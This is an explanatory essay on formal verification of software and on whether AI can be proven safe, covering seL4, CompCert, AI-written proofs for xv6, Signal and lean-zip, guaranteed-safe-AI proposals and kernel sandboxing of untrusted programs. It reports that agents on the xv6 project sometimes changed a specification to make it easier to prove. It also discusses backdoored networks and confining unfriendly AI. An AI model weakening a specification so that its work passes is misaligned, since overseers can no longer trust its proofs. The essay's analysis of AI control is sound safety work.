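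The user does not have to trust the supplier, the supplier's compiler or the network that delivered the file. If someone alters the binary on the way, the proof will usually no longer fit it, and the user's computer will reject the file. If the proof still fits, the altered program still obeys the policy. Unlike the signature on the bad XZ archive, which established only who had released it, the proof concerns what the binary does.

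Making the supplier find the proof also avoids two mathematical obstacles. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent the check, because the checker only has to verify a proof that has already been found. An attacker also can't get past the check by hiding an overdose behind a cryptographic trigger. If any input makes the pump deliver an overdose, the statement that it never does so is false. A sound system of logic contains no proof of a false statement, so the user rejects the program.

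Proving that a program obeys a safety policy rules out a particular harm only if the policy covers it. For example, the software in a medical pump can obey a policy against writing outside its own memory and still kill a patient.

### What two landmark proofs cover

When asr wrote in 2012 that provably correct compilers and kernels were very close, one of each already existed. The kernel is seL4, which keeps programs apart and controls what each may use. Its developers, now at the Australian research group Trustworthy Systems, proved that 7,500 of its 8,700 lines of C follow an exact description of how the kernel should behave. They wrote the 200,000 lines of proof by hand and checked them with Isabelle, a proof assistant (software for writing and checking proofs). The project took about 25 person-years, including the kernel's design and much new research. Trustworthy Systems has put the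 cost of verified software for critical uses at $200 to $400 per line of code.

The proof rules out buffer overflows and several other common types of error, according to seL4, though not every property holds on every type of processor. It also rules out some backdoors, because the proof would fail if the verified code did anything that the description forbids, however innocent the code looked. A line that quietly gave a program complete control, like the one someone slipped into a copy of Linux in 2003, would have been very hard to get past the proof. For some processors, an automatic tool also proves that the binary matches the C code, which would expose an altered compiler like Thompson's.

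seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what people still have to take on trust. This includes about 340 lines of assembly code, written directly as machine instructions, and 1,200 lines that start the kernel up. The hardware must work as described, and nobody may have tampered with it. Devices that read and write memory without going through the processor must behave themselves. The proof that secrets do not leak leaves out timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

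The developers argue that such a list helps because people can concentrate on a few specific points instead of thousands of lines. They are right about the assembly code, which reviewers can read. The assumption about hardware is harder to check, since a sabotaged chip or a bit flipped by Rowhammer would make it false without introducing any error into the proof.

CompCert is a C compiler that comes with a proof that its output does what the source code specifies. AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert*, from the company that sells the compiler, reports that the proof is 100,000 lines long and took six person-years. AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation* quotes researchers who tested compilers with randomly generated programs. In early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert was the only one they had tested that they could not get to produce wrong code.

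CompCert will faithfully translate a malicious program. It could also mistranslate a program where its proof depends on something unproved, and Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) look for such places in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. For example, the formal description of C or of the processor might contain a mistake, and CompCert calls some outside algorithms in ways that could let errors in.

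The seL4 developers tried compiling the kernel with CompCert years ago. In *Compiling seL4 with CompCert*, a discussion on the project's forum, one of them explains that the kernel ran more slowly and that there would still have been a gap between the kernel's proof and the compiler's. The proofs use different logics, and nobody could be certain that C code had the same meaning in both.

### Proofs written by AI

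In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. Language models make mistakes, but he argued in *Prediction* (2025) that for proofs "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. In March 2026 mainstream use still looked some way off. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) used a theorem from seL4 to show why existing models struggled with real software.

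By July, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) had tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 on Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* describes how they deleted the human proofs of 4,257 lemmas, the smaller theorems that make up the library's core, and asked the agent to prove them again without internet access. It proved all of them in about 380 hours, 79 per cent at the first attempt. Earlier AI systems had proved between 12 and 48 per cent on collections that were mostly easier. The agent also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries. However, experts had already written the statements to be proved, so the test measured the ability to find proofs, not to decide what needs proving.

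In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), the MIT researchers Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the whole kernel of xv6, a small teaching operating system that was not designed for verification. They planned the proof, and AI agents wrote its 1.6 million lines in 102 days, including the time to build the underlying framework. The theorem is about the binary, so they did not have to trust the compiler. When they changed the kernel and recompiled it, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours, a job that people would hardly have been willing to do after each change.

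The 102 days for xv6 and the 25 person-years for seL4 are not directly comparable, because the seL4 figure includes designing the kernel, and seL4's proofs cover secrecy, which the xv6 theorem leaves out. The work on xv6 also found ten bugs in the kernel, one of which could have let a new program run leftover instructions from an earlier one. It found another bug in the trusted base, in the standard model of the RISC-V processor, which the proof takes as its description of the hardware.

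Larger results followed in October and November:

| Software | What the proofs cover | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| 123 open-source libraries | 239 test programs do not crash on any input under 64 megabytes | 180 million |
| Signal's messaging library | Secrecy and authentication in one-to-one messaging | 6.5 million |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), on joint work with the company Theorem. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the total length. The libraries already had tests that fed them large numbers of inputs to see whether they crashed, and Claude proved that no permitted input would cause a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers only the tested entry points, on a modelled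 computer. Avoiding a crash is also a modest requirement, since a backdoor can copy passwords to a stranger without crashing anything.

The Signal result is narrower but more informative about security. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) connected the security of the protocol, the rules by which two phones exchange encrypted messages, to the machine code that carries it out. One of the security properties is that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. The proofs cover a test program built from the library, not the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

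Companies also use proofs in everyday development. Lean (2026), the project behind the proof assistant of that name, reports that Microsoft verifies the Rust code of SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, as its engineers write it. Son Ho, one of the engineers, said, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

### Checking the statement

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when someone attacked AI-verified software. Ten agents had written and verified lean-zip, a program for compressing files. Its main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The blogger removed the proofs, so as not to discourage the attacker, and had a Claude agent look for faults over a weekend. In 105 million test runs it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

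It did find a way to crash the unverified part that reads archive files. It also found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To hold n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. The sum was stored in 64 bits, which can only hold numbers below 2⁶⁴, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 it wrapped round to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes for data that could be far longer. The theorem about compression was still true of lean-zip as a mathematical function, but the running program also contained code that had only been assumed to work.

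People have to read the specification too, and it can be long. The definitions behind the xv6 theorem about what appears on the screen fill 4,627 lines, and the processor model another 21,000, compared with 6,657 for the kernel itself. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. Someone has to check the processor model, and it is worth checking carefully because other projects can reuse it.

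Mistakes in a specification can be hard to see. Late in their project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to confirm that everything was finished, and learned that their theorem about recovering from a power cut assumed a fresh disk after every reboot, so there was nothing to recover. The proof was valid, so the checker accepted it. An agent had recorded the assumption in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full. Early in the project, agents had also sometimes changed a specification to make it easier to prove.

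Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specifications and models have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, reached a similar view after directing AI agents through five weeks of verified work, from application code to chip design. He left all the proofs to the checker, but only a person can decide whether a specification describes what people want. He has agents restate each theorem in simpler terms, with a proof that the simpler version follows from the original, so the restatement may omit some of what the agents proved but can't overstate it.

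### Could anyone prove that an AI is safe?

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people should build powerful AI so that it provably meets requirements set by humans, and that this is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled AGI. They distinguish AGI that merely turns out to be safe from AGI that people had very good reason to expect would be safe. If a guarantee has to be a proof, their claim that this is the only way is close to true by definition, and it does not show that anyone can build provably safe AGI.

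*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, bases a safety guarantee on three components. A world model describes how the AI's surroundings respond to its actions, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts. The guarantee may instead be an upper limit on the probability of failure.

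The pump can illustrate this. A valve that limits each dose doesn't stop many permitted doses from adding up. Suppose the world model is that a patient's body removes at least 20 per cent of the drug in it every hour, and the specification is that the body never holds more than 30 milligrams. A neural network proposes a dose each hour, and a small program cuts anything above 6 milligrams down to 6. If the body holds 30 milligrams or less before an hour passes, it holds at most

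0.8 × 30 + 6 = 30

milligrams afterwards. A patient who starts below the limit therefore stays below it, whatever the network proposes and whatever triggers its weights contain.

If the patient's kidneys are failing and remove only 10 per cent an hour, the amount can reach 33 milligrams after one hour and then climb towards 60. The proof contains no error, but its model does not fit this patient.

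Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, has raised an extreme form of this objection, that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. A more pressing worry is that a patient's kidneys might be failing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the model needs to describe only what matters for the specification, and that it can err on the side of caution. The pump's designers could assume that the body removes only 5 per cent of the drug an hour. The highest safe dose would then be 1.5 milligrams, since 0.95 × 30 + 1.5 = 30, but this might be too little to help most patients. For an AI that deals with people, companies and other AI systems, nobody knows how to write a model that is cautious enough to trust but still lets the AI do anything useful.

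Defining harm may be harder still. Doctors can agree on the limit of 30 milligrams, but "dangerous" has no formal definition. Supporters can reply that engineers never prove a bridge safe in every sense, only that it will carry certain loads, and that a list of narrow specifications is better than none. That seems right for the harms on the list, but an unfriendly AI could still cause one that nobody thought to include.

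A third difficulty is that neural networks are hard to prove things about unless they are very small. For a very small network, researchers can prove facts about whole ranges of inputs. The pump's earlier network refuses a dose when s = dose − 0.2 × body mass is above zero. For any dose from 14 to 15 milligrams and any mass from 59 to 61 kilograms, s lies between 14 − 12.2 = 1.8 and 15 − 11.8 = 3.2, so the network always refuses. Researchers can compute such ranges through many layers, but the ranges tend to widen at each layer until they are too broad to show what the network will do. Better methods exist, but they typically prove that small changes to a picture will not change the label an image classifier gives it, which is much weaker than proving that a large language model will not deceive its users.

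Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid the problem by requiring proofs about an AI's actions instead of its network. An AI's calculations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so people could require even an AI that nobody understands to prove that each action it recommends is safe. This is proof-carrying code applied to actions, and it is more realistic than it was in 2023 because AI has become good at writing proofs. *On Controllability of AI* quotes an intuition that proving anything significant about extremely complex systems is most likely impossible. The proofs about xv6 and Signal weaken that claim for conventional software. But a proof about an action still needs a definition of harm and a model of what the action will lead to, and those have not become easier to produce in the same way.

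### Proving what a program can reach

A less ambitious plan is to prove limits on what a program can access, such as files, networks and other programs, without proving anything about its aims. The operating system enforces these limits, so the proof is about the operating system and doesn't require anyone to understand the program.

The xv6 theorem includes a guarantee of this type. A user can run any unverified program in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the kernel enforces. The program can print anything, but it cannot damage the kernel, and it can change files only through those that were already open to it when it started. After the next restart, the computer again behaves exactly as specified. This holds for every program, including one that contains a cryptographic trigger or an unfriendly neural network.

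seL4's proofs go further. They show that a program cannot change data it has no right to change, or read what it has no right to read, apart from what it might learn through timing. On seL4, the software that operates a network card runs as an ordinary program, so the kernel can deny another program any contact with it.

The assumptions behind these proofs are harder to meet for large models, because they usually run on GPUs, which can read and write memory without going through the main processor. The seL4 developers require that such devices be absent or well behaved, and say that the software controlling them must be verified for the proof to carry over. Most AI systems also run on Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code and no such proof.

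The limits protect people only to the extent that they withhold access, and a useful AI system needs some access. The xv6 theorem does not restrict what a sandboxed program prints, so a chatbot confined this way could still give a patient lethal advice. A coding agent confined to one repository cannot touch the rest of the disk, but it can write underhanded code in that repository, and that code will run with whatever permissions its users give it.
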